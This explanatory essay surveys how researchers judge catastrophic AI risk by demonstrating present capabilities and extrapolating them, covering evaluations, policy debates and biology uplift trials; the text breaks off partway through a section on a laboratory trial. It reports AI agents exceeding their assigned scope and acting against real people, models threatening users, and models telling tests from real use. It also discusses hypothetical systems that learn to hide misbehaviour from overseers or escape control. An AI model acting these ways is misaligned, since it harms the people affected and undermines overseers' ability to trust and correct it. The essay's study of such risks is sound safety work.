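# Judging catastrophic AI risk by demonstrating present capabilities and extrapolating to future models

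## What is being claimed, and what counts as evidence

Researchers use the two-step method to judge whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. They first demonstrate what present AI systems can do, usually on a task related to a serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. They then estimate how fast the ability has been growing and extrapolate to what later systems will probably be able to do. Developers and governments use the answer to decide which precautions to prepare, and by when.

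The method extrapolates from present models because the systems that might cause a catastrophe may not exist yet and so can't be tested. Researchers can test existing systems, but those may not be dangerous. As Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, evaluators can interact directly with an existing model but can only infer the abilities of a future one from the models they have.

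*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) puts the rough scale of a catastrophe at tens of thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also includes severe political disruption, such as the outbreak of a war between states. A catastrophic capability is an ability that would let an AI system, or a person using one, do harm on about that scale.

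### The argument and its premises

Written out, the method is an argument with four premises:

1. Present systems can do X.
2. Ability of this kind has been growing at rate r.
3. The growth will continue long enough to carry the ability from X to some higher level Y.
4. At level Y, the ability would permit catastrophic harm.

If all four hold, systems with a catastrophic capability are on the way, and r gives a rough date.

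A family with a growing puppy and a one-metre garden fence reasons in the same way. The puppy cleared a 30 cm hurdle last month and clears 40 cm now. At 10 cm a month, it will clear the fence in six months, so the family has until then to build a higher one. Today's jump shows only that the puppy can clear 40 cm. The family gets the rate by comparing two jumps over the same kind of hurdle. They are guessing that the rate will hold for another six months, and the guess is a poor one if the breed stops growing early. Whether the dog comes to harm once it gets over the fence depends on how dangerous the road outside is.

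AI researchers more often fit exponential trends, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals. If an ability measures A today and doubles every d months, it reaches level Y after d × log₂(Y/A) months. For example, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, charts the time horizon of successive models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In an invented example, the time horizon is 2 hours today, the danger level is 32 hours and the doubling time is six months, so four doublings remain and the wait is two years. If the testers failed to draw out the system's full ability and its true time horizon is 8 hours, only two doublings remain and the wait is one year. Setting the danger level four times too high causes the same error. An error in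 the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion, so it matters more the further off the danger level is.

A capability demonstration is a test or public display in which a system performs a task relevant to a risk. It is strong evidence that present systems can perform that task, but the rest of the argument, including the extrapolation to future models, needs other support. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of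 its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result reflects the models' capabilities, which exceed what an ordinary user can get from them.

Zero Energy therefore shows that present systems can break into a fairly well-defended simulated network. The rate of improvement is much harder to determine. One model always failed the test and its successors always passed, so the results don't show how much better the successors are. In April 2026, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the developer Anthropic, was the first to complete an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Models progressed from the weak network to the strong one within eight months, which is fast, but the two tests share no scale on which to fit a trend. Being able to demonstrate an ability also does not guarantee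 being able to forecast it. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

Whether growth will continue depends on its causes, chiefly the scale of training and improvements in method. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that performance often improves with scale so regularly that researchers can describe the relationship as a law, but that the harmful behaviours that emerge in larger models are difficult to predict and may be missed in studies of smaller ones. So a smooth trend in general performance is some reason to expect more ability, but a weaker reason to expect a particular dangerous ability on a particular date.

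Whether AI at level Y would permit a catastrophe depends partly on which networks or laboratories an attacker could reach and how well people defend them. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups intent on extreme harm often fail. The required level also differs from harm to harm, so Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, arranges harms along a spectrum according to the ability each one needs. Test scores do not directly show whether an attacker could cause any of these harms. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. It will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but an attacker's tasks would not be drawn from it.

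### Lower and upper bounds

People also use this kind of argument to conclude that danger is not close. METR did so in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. It estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes for a 50% chance of success, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged this consistent with the existing trend. It also found no risk-critical changes in the model's architecture or training incentives. METR had earlier concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a system copies itself outside human control. It judged the new model to be a low-risk example of such incremental development.

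A reassuring conclusion of this sort needs an upper bound on a system's ability, meaning a level that the system certainly does not exceed. An alarming conclusion needs only a lower bound, a level that the system certainly has, and one success is enough to establish it. Failures do not establish an upper bound. A puppy that refuses a 60 cm hurdle may be tired, or nobody may have offered it a treat, or it may not yet have noticed a garden chair it could use to get over. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of an ability, from performance, its successful display. Testers observe performance and have to infer competence from it.

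The gap between the two can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error that attackers use to take over programs. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Treating the 5% as an upper bound would therefore have been wrong by a factor of twenty. The top of METR's range, 350 minutes, is not an upper bound in this sense either. The range reflects statistical uncertainty about performance on METR's tasks with METR's set-up, and a better set-up could move the whole range.

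Barnett and Thiergart consider this limit fundamental, since no number of failed tests can prove that a model is unable to do something. That seems right if the standard is proof, but failure after a long and well-equipped effort is still evidence, and they allow that it could be enough in one case, when the concern is human attackers. Testers then need to find only what attackers could find. If testers have better access and more skill and still cannot get the dangerous behaviour, attackers probably cannot either. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this condition, and think it extremely likely that testers overlook important routes to harm or fail to bring out the models' full abilities.

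### Capability and propensity

AI testing distinguishes between a capability, which is something a system can do, and a propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as what it "tends to do". A system may have a capability and never use it.

The two also behave differently as quantities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of capability, in which the probability of success on a task is

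P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. More ability always raises P. For a propensity they multiply two curves of this kind, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so both too little and too much aversion to risk lead to a worse choice. In tests on six families of language models, measurements of capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

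Fitting a trend to capabilities makes sense because developers are trying to increase them, but a propensity can rise or fall from one model to the next. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. One developer's test of one behaviour is too little evidence to conclude that more capable models generally behave better, but it does show that nobody could have projected the second figure from the first.

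Shevlane and colleagues deal with the problem by setting propensity aside. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. The rule is cautious, and it explains why most demonstrations concern what a system can do.

Misuse by people and harm from a system's own actions call for different evidence. In misuse, a person supplies the intention, and the model's tendencies matter mainly through what it refuses to do. A system's own actions, however, can cause harm that nobody intended. In August 2026, for example, AISI reported that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test, going beyond their assigned task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment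 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the testers had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

Misuse and misalignment also differ in when the danger arises. A developer can test a finished model for misuse and decide not to release it, provided that nobody steals it first. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned system could do serious damage before the final tests, during training or while only the developer's staff are using it. For that kind of harm, a forecast made before training is much more useful than a test made afterwards, but such forecasts also have the least evidence to draw on. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks are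 now emerging earlier, during AI development.

### Who runs the tests

Developers test their own models and publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Outside organisations do some of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has tested models from American and Chinese developers, including Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Outside testers are not always fully independent. METR examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications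 and legal team had to approve the published report. OpenAI could therefore have withheld the results, though that is no reason to think they are wrong.

The practice took much of its present shape in 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from developers, universities and research institutes, proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to use them harmfully. They listed nine such capabilities:

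- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (for example, distinguishing a test from real use)
- self-proliferation (escaping from a local environment and running further AI systems)

The proposal already included extrapolation. Before a large training run, developers were to test weaker models, try to forecast the results for the planned one, and delay or pause the run if the results were worrying enough. The proposal also warned that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale, which makes such forecasts much harder, and it called testing necessary but not sufficient.

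Early tests were modest. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 and an early Claude model could self-proliferate. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word.

The 2023 entry on cyber-offence includes finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and making good decisions once inside a network. By December 2026, existing systems can do most of what it describes. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led testing the model found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. "Critical" is one of OpenAI's capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger precautions are needed. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same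 rating in November.

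## Why start from what systems can do now, and why some object

The two-step method ties a claim about catastrophe to something people can check today. Researchers disagree about whether to start there. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from Google to Anthropic in March 2025, argued for starting there in two essays that year. He tells readers that he stands to gain financially if language models succeed, and that they should take this into account when reading his opinion.

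### Starting with the harms people find plausible

Carlini wrote the March essay as a message to his younger self. In 2019 OpenAI had just built GPT-2, an early language model, and invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss what it might lead to. Carlini went as Google's representative, to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, so he was correct about that model, but he now says he was "right for the wrong reasons". GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and the guests who worried about what later tools of the same kind might do had the better argument. Carlini had considered only what the present system could do, which was very little.

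The argument that Carlini thinks should have changed his mind starts from how capable a system must be to cause each harm. In early 2025 he judged that large-scale phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, needed models not much better than those of the day. Mass surveillance needed slightly better models, and mass unemployment considerably better ones. Letting one person make a biological weapon would take a still more capable model, and wiping out humanity, which he calls "Doom", would take the most capable of all. Progress might stop before systems become that capable, so the extreme harms are less likely than the lesser ones and would come later. He concludes that anyone trying to persuade a doubter should start with harms the doubter already finds plausible. Once people have policies against those harms, they can extend the policies to worse ones.

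At the lower end of the scale, cost matters as much as skill. A convincing phishing message takes a human attacker hours or days of research on the victim, so it is profitable only against valuable targets. Carlini estimated that the price of using models had fallen by a factor of 100 over three years, and expected such attacks to become almost free if that continued. A hypothetical attack that costs $200 in labour and brings in $50 on average loses money, but at $2 it would be worth trying on millions of people. The attack becomes profitable without any increase in the attacker's skill, so forecasts of harms like this should extrapolate price.

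*Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, November 2025) compares AI to a coal-fired power station. People who live near the station object to the soot, and people far away object to global warming. Both groups want less coal burnt, and Carlini thinks people worried about present AI harms and people worried about future ones are allies in the same way. Some critics reply that talk of extinction distracts from harms already happening. Carlini answers that researchers are not interchangeable, and that he wants to recruit people who are making models more capable, not those already working on some other harm. He accepts that the alliance could break down over, for example, a rule that every computer chip must report its calculations to a government. Someone who expects extinction would find the rule reasonable, while someone who doesn't would see it as a needless loss of privacy.

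He also admits that he cannot tell whether progress will stall or whether models will be able to do almost anything within a few years, so he recommends deciding in advance what to think in each case by writing if-then statements. For example, he promises to support the open release of models as long as they can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. The March essay also uses if-then statements to win over sceptics, who give up nothing by agreeing to controls on a kind of AI that they believe will never exist.

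This works only if both sides can later agree that the condition has been met. People could argue for years over whether a model "easily" helps, so a useful statement has to specify a test and a result. Developers have since made if-then commitments part of company policy.

### Would the lesser harms come first?

Carlini claims that any world that ends in Doom is a world where other very bad things happen first. If so, Doom can't be more likely than those other bad things. The weak point is the assumption that they always happen first.

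AI abilities do not all improve at the same rate. In March 2025 Carlini named two that would clearly let models cause havoc: finding unknown flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, and factoring large numbers quickly, which would break much of today's encryption. He set them aside as too obviously bad to need discussion and wrote about cheaper, less skilled attacks. GPT-6 Astra could find operating-system flaws before AI had caused mass unemployment, a harm to which Carlini gave a whole section. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at some simpler ones. A jagged system could acquire one very dangerous skill while still too unreliable to cause the milder harms.

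A lesser harm can also be possible without happening, because criminals haven't tried it yet or because defences hold. The public then gets no warning, even though the ability exists.

Carlini gives two conditions under which his argument fails. One, which he thinks unlikely, is a "fast takeoff", in which a superhuman model follows the first generally capable one within days or weeks, perhaps because the system rewrites its own code. Lesser harms might still occur, but nobody would have time to react. The other, which he does not rule out, is that the lesser harms arrive slowly and visibly, and society gets used to them. Courts would still be arguing about who is liable, and legislators about how to support the unemployed, when a truly dangerous model appeared.

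Both conditions depend on whether the gap between the first serious harms and the catastrophe is longer than the time people need to respond. If the gap is two years and a country needs three to pass and enforce a law, building up from lesser harms fails even though nothing sudden has happened. The gap shrinks if AI speeds up AI research and so shortens the doubling time.

There is some evidence that a government can act on a model's capabilities alone, without waiting for a disaster. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI limited an early release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models over their cyber capabilities. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, and a short delay is a much smaller step than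 the lasting policies that Carlini's argument relies on.

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, describes how even a prompt response can fail if it treats only the symptoms. He uses a method he calls nearcasting, in which he assumes that AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives while everything else is much as it is today, then works out what would probably happen. Like the two-step method, nearcasting starts from the present, but it produces a story rather than a measurement. It is most useful if such AI comes soon, because the rest of the world will have had little time to change. Unlike weather forecasters, nearcasters have no record of hits and misses to learn from. Karnofsky thinks the details of his story are very unlikely to match the future.

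In the story, customer-service systems give false information, and companies train them to stop. More capable systems later fake research data and steal money, and companies train them out of that too. Reported incidents become rare. But the training has also taught the systems to avoid getting caught, and they begin to plan further ahead. One employee points to a chart in which incidents fall as models become more powerful, and projects that a large enough model will never cause one. A colleague answers that the chart would look the same if the systems were getting better at hiding.

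The employee in the story uses the two-step method but measures the wrong thing. The chart shows only detected incidents, so it can fall while actual incidents rise. If actual incidents double from 100 to 200 while the chance of detecting each one falls from 50% to 5%, the chart's total drops from 50 to 10. Karnofsky's story is fiction and shows only that this could happen. One part of it has some support, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests.

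### Arguing from superintelligence itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known defenders of the view that advanced AI would cause human extinction, do not start from present abilities. Carlini points out that they mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. They hold that if anyone uses anything like today's methods and understanding to build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, everyone on Earth will die.

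This claim is about a kind of system that nobody has built yet. It doesn't depend on a growth rate or specify a date. If it is true, it was already true in 2019, when the best language models were as weak as GPT-2, and test scores from present models are only weak evidence for or against it.

Karnofsky also argues that the risk is substantial, though not certain. Developers reward a system when human judges approve of what it does. Because judges make mistakes, training sometimes rewards a system for misleading them, and the system may end up with aims nobody intended. A capable system with unintended aims might well seek power and resources, since these help with almost any aim.

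Karnofsky also explains why tests of weaker systems might not reveal the problem. A system that behaves well while people control it may behave differently once it could take control. He calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who had to guess how his daughters would behave once he had given them his power. Today's systems may also be too limited to show the behaviour that matters. He calls this the lab mice problem, because testing such systems is like studying a human disease only in mice.

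Carlini disagrees with most of the book, but he grants that a machine better than people at everything probably could threaten humanity's existence. He criticizes readers who dismiss the book as science fiction, since today's language models would have sounded like science fiction ten years ago. He wants them to find counterarguments with a scientific basis, but he offers none in the essay and says he doesn't know how to do effective research on misalignment. His case for starting from present harms is therefore about how to persuade people and what to do first, and it does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares.

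The two sides disagree about how much people can learn from one generation of AI about the next. If dangerous aims appear early, in weak and clumsy forms, testers can find them and follow how they change. If such aims appear only when a system is strong enough to succeed, testers will find nothing wrong until it is too late. Present evidence does not settle which is right, and the two approaches suit different decisions. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is little help to a developer deciding whether to release next month's model, because it doesn't distinguish between models that fall short of superintelligence. A test of hacking skill is just as little help to a government deciding whether to let anyone build a superintelligence.

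### Whom a demonstration can persuade

Carlini's strategy also depends on people changing their minds when they see what AI can do, but well-informed sceptics often don't. Someone who understands a system's code and training data can usually explain why it behaved as it did. If the behaviour was to be expected, the sceptic sees no new reason to worry. Every program does what its code and data make it do, so a sceptic can give this answer to any demonstration.

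A capability can be dangerous even if people can explain it, just as a bomb is dangerous even though people know exactly how it works. A result can also easily seem obvious after people have seen it. Testers can guard against this by asking sceptics to write down beforehand what they expect the system to do and what result would change their minds.

Some sceptics do predict the result but are calm for another reason. Suppose the family with the puppy has an uncle who breeds dogs. He expected the puppy to clear 40 cm, but he isn't worried because he believes the road outside is quiet, and testing the puppy on more hurdles can't show whether he is right about the road. Similarly, a person may accept everything that a demonstration shows about an AI system and still trust that no company would release a dangerous one, or that a government would step in. Only evidence about companies and governments,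 not about algorithms, could change that person's mind.

It therefore helps to know what a sceptic doubts. Some sceptics think AI will not be able to do anything very dangerous for a long time. A capability demonstration is direct evidence against this view. The Zero Energy result, for example, should change the mind of anyone who thought AI could not break into a defended network without human help.

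Others expect AI to become very capable but doubt that it will be misaligned. They may believe that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand that it ought to be kind. Examples of bad behaviour are some evidence against this, but they can reply that a more intelligent system would have known better. If the testers instructed the system to behave badly, the demonstration shows that it can do so but is little evidence of how it tends to behave. A sceptic could reasonably dismiss a test in which a model pursued a goal people gave it, but take it seriously if a model trained only to predict text began pursuing goals of its own.

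Doubts that an AI could take over are the hardest to answer. A person may accept that a capable AI could turn against people and still believe that people would keep it under control. Nobody can safely test this by staging a real takeover. Testers can only test parts of one, such as escaping a closed test environment, and even these tests carry some danger, as AISI found when its agents acted against real people.

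Demonstrations may be worth the effort even if they don't convince everyone, as long as they convince enough decision-makers. If people could gain money or political power by warning of disasters without evidence, false warnings would be rewarded as much as true ones. Demanding demonstrations discourages false warnings, but it also silences true warnings about harms that nobody can safely demonstrate.

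### How much evidence a government should require

The same problem arises in a dispute about AI law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence. That September, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. It warned that a major law based on a poor understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. It also called on researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines.

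Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that many of the people calling for evidence-based policy at the time opposed SB 1047 and doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. It took them to mean that governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until there was more evidence. That reading oversimplifies the position of Bommasani and colleagues, who expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future and called for an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of real misuse. They also proposed a blueprint, in effect a set of if-then statements for a whole society, that would match possible conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to suitable policies.

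Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard of evidence makes governments neglect certain risks. One reason is that companies hold much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers their staff notice, because opponents could use the documents in court. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others, and a record without accidents can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

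Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. They also say that five of the seventeen people who signed the 2024 proposal had business interests in AI that the proposal did not disclose. A later note said that several had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. These interests are a reason to read the proposal carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

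Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by forbidding the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessment and report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures and argue that the burden would be light, because leading developers have already promised to carry out the most demanding ones.

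The two sides are close on transparency. Bommasani and colleagues also favour more of it, and suggest that a register of capable models might help. Later documents also support transparency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) responds to gaps in the evidence by exploring public transparency, access for outside researchers and reporting of harmful events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that policymakers set up reporting by the leading developers to generate evidence.

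The remaining dispute is over whether to adopt costly substantive rules against a harm that nobody has yet seen. One standard of evidence can't fit every rule. A precaution is worth its cost C if p × e × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss and e is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the loss is $100 billion, a reporting rule that costs $10 million and would prevent a tenth of the loss is worth adopting if p is above 0.1%. A ban that costs $10 billion and would prevent half of the loss is worth adopting only if p is above 20%. These figures are invented, but they show why the cheap rule can rest on much weaker evidence than the expensive one.

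The objection to this reasoning is that nobody knows p. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. If so, the calculation cannot justify either a ban or waiting, since waiting assumes that p is low. The two-step method can narrow the range for p, though not to an exact figure, by showing which of the necessary abilities already exist and how fast the others are growing.

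Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma" in their February 2026 report. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy. It finds strong evidence for some risks, including harm from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, the evidence comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report uses evidence published before December 2025, so it predates the models that broke into Zero Energy. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at that time lacked the capabilities to escape human control.

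In July, a UN scientific panel similarly warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two views are not wholly independent.

Some developers have already acted without conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would give such help, and the companies still released them with the safeguards in place.

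## Choosing a test that bears on the catastrophe

The companies that could not rule out that their AI systems would help someone make biological weapons had plenty of test results. But most biology tests for AI were written questions or short computer exercises, and making a weapon takes more than answering questions correctly. To learn whether a system makes a catastrophe more likely, testers have to work out how the catastrophe would happen, identify the steps that AI could change, and test the system on those steps.

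### From a feared outcome to a testable step

"AI helps someone make a weapon" is too vague to test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, makes the claim more precise with the image of a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The rungs are the resources for reaching that point, such as expertise, money, equipment and materials, and AI may supply some that they lack.

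How much a model's help matters depends on who receives it. A model may be able to explain uranium enrichment, but it cannot supply uranium or centrifuges, so a novice remains about as far from a nuclear weapon as before. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has much of the equipment but may lack expert advice. A testable claim therefore has to name the harm, the people who would cause it, what they already have and the obstacle that AI is supposed to remove.

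Testers can then write the path to harm as a series of steps and estimate the chance of success at each. The figures below are invented.

| Step | Unaided person | AI helps with planning | AI also helps with practical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a feasible goal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Make a workable plan | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Obtain what the plan needs | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Do the practical work | 2% | 2% | 40% |
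| Finish before anyone intervenes | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Successes per 100,000 attempts** | **5** | **20** | **400** |

An unaided person completes the whole path with probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.00005, or 5 times in 100,000. An AI that raises success at planning from 20% to 80% would look impressive in a test of planning. It would also make completing the whole path four times as likely, but that adds only 15 successes per 100,000 attempts, because hardly anyone can do the practical work. How much those 15 matter depends on how many people try and how much harm each success does.

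Suppose a later model raises success at the practical work to 40%, so the total jumps to 400. Without the help with planning, the total would be only 100, so that help now adds far more than before. An ability can therefore seem harmless for years and become dangerous when another ability improves. For the two-step method, the most important trend to watch is usually the one in the bottleneck ability.

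Defenders can use AI too. If it helped them intervene sooner and cut attackers' chance of finishing from 25% to 5%, the 400 successes would fall to 80.

Multiplying the figures assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. That is rarely true of people. Someone who is good at practical work is probably also better than average at planning. In the extreme case, the 2% of unaided people who can do the practical work could also do everything else, so 2% of attempts would succeed, 400 times the multiplied figure. Testers can avoid the assumption by having the same people attempt several steps in a row.

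The list of steps may also be wrong. People can skip a difficult step, pay someone else to do it or find another route. Testing a model only on the listed steps would miss any dangerous capability that the list leaves out.

### Proxy tasks and uplift

Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so testers use a proxy, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. A poor proxy makes even a careful experiment irrelevant. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to check the proxy. Researchers first describe many tasks along the same dimensions and calculate how similar they are. Then they test whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks that resemble it. The paper's example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on new data, meaning that the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance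 on the other tasks.

That is a low bar, since it could leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Testers also can't use the method to check the final step, from safe tasks to the dangerous one, because nobody can run the dangerous task, so they have to argue that the proxy contains the same difficulties.

They also need to know what people can do without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as search engines, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on what the model produced. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with their other resources, and Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as a ratio:

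U = performance with AI / performance without AI.

If 30% of people succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, U is 3. If nobody succeeds without it and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat the result as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small study, that could easily be a false alarm, because if the true success rate without AI is 5%, a group of 20 people has about a 36% chance of producing no successes.

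### Biology on paper

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) was an early attempt at such a comparison. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers and wrote plans over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, while eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan's viability from 1 to 9. The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the others 3.52, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. No plan was good enough to work. Some of the models' answers looked alarming but mostly repeated what was already on the internet, which testers would have found hard to judge without a comparison group.

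With only twelve teams, which differed greatly in skill, the experiment could detect only a very large effect. An extra team of people experienced with language models wrote the highest-scoring plan, but its success on the biology came mainly from careful reading of published research. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the experiment partly tested its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues said that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and that future models could change the risk. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes RAND's conclusion in a much less qualified form, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. That wording extends a result about two models in 2023 to language models in general.

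Later models did much better on written tasks. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the chance of success rose by a smaller factor. If 10% of people had succeeded without AI, for example, about 34% would have succeeded with it. Leading models also outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge, planning experiments and working out why an experiment had failed.

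AI had greatly improved the planning step listed in the table. Finding out whether it had also improved the practical work required a laboratory.

### Biology in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together were a simplified model of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to a group that had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had access only to the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results did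 not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI made no significant difference on this main measure.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest case was growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they used a statistical model to combine the data and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial help).

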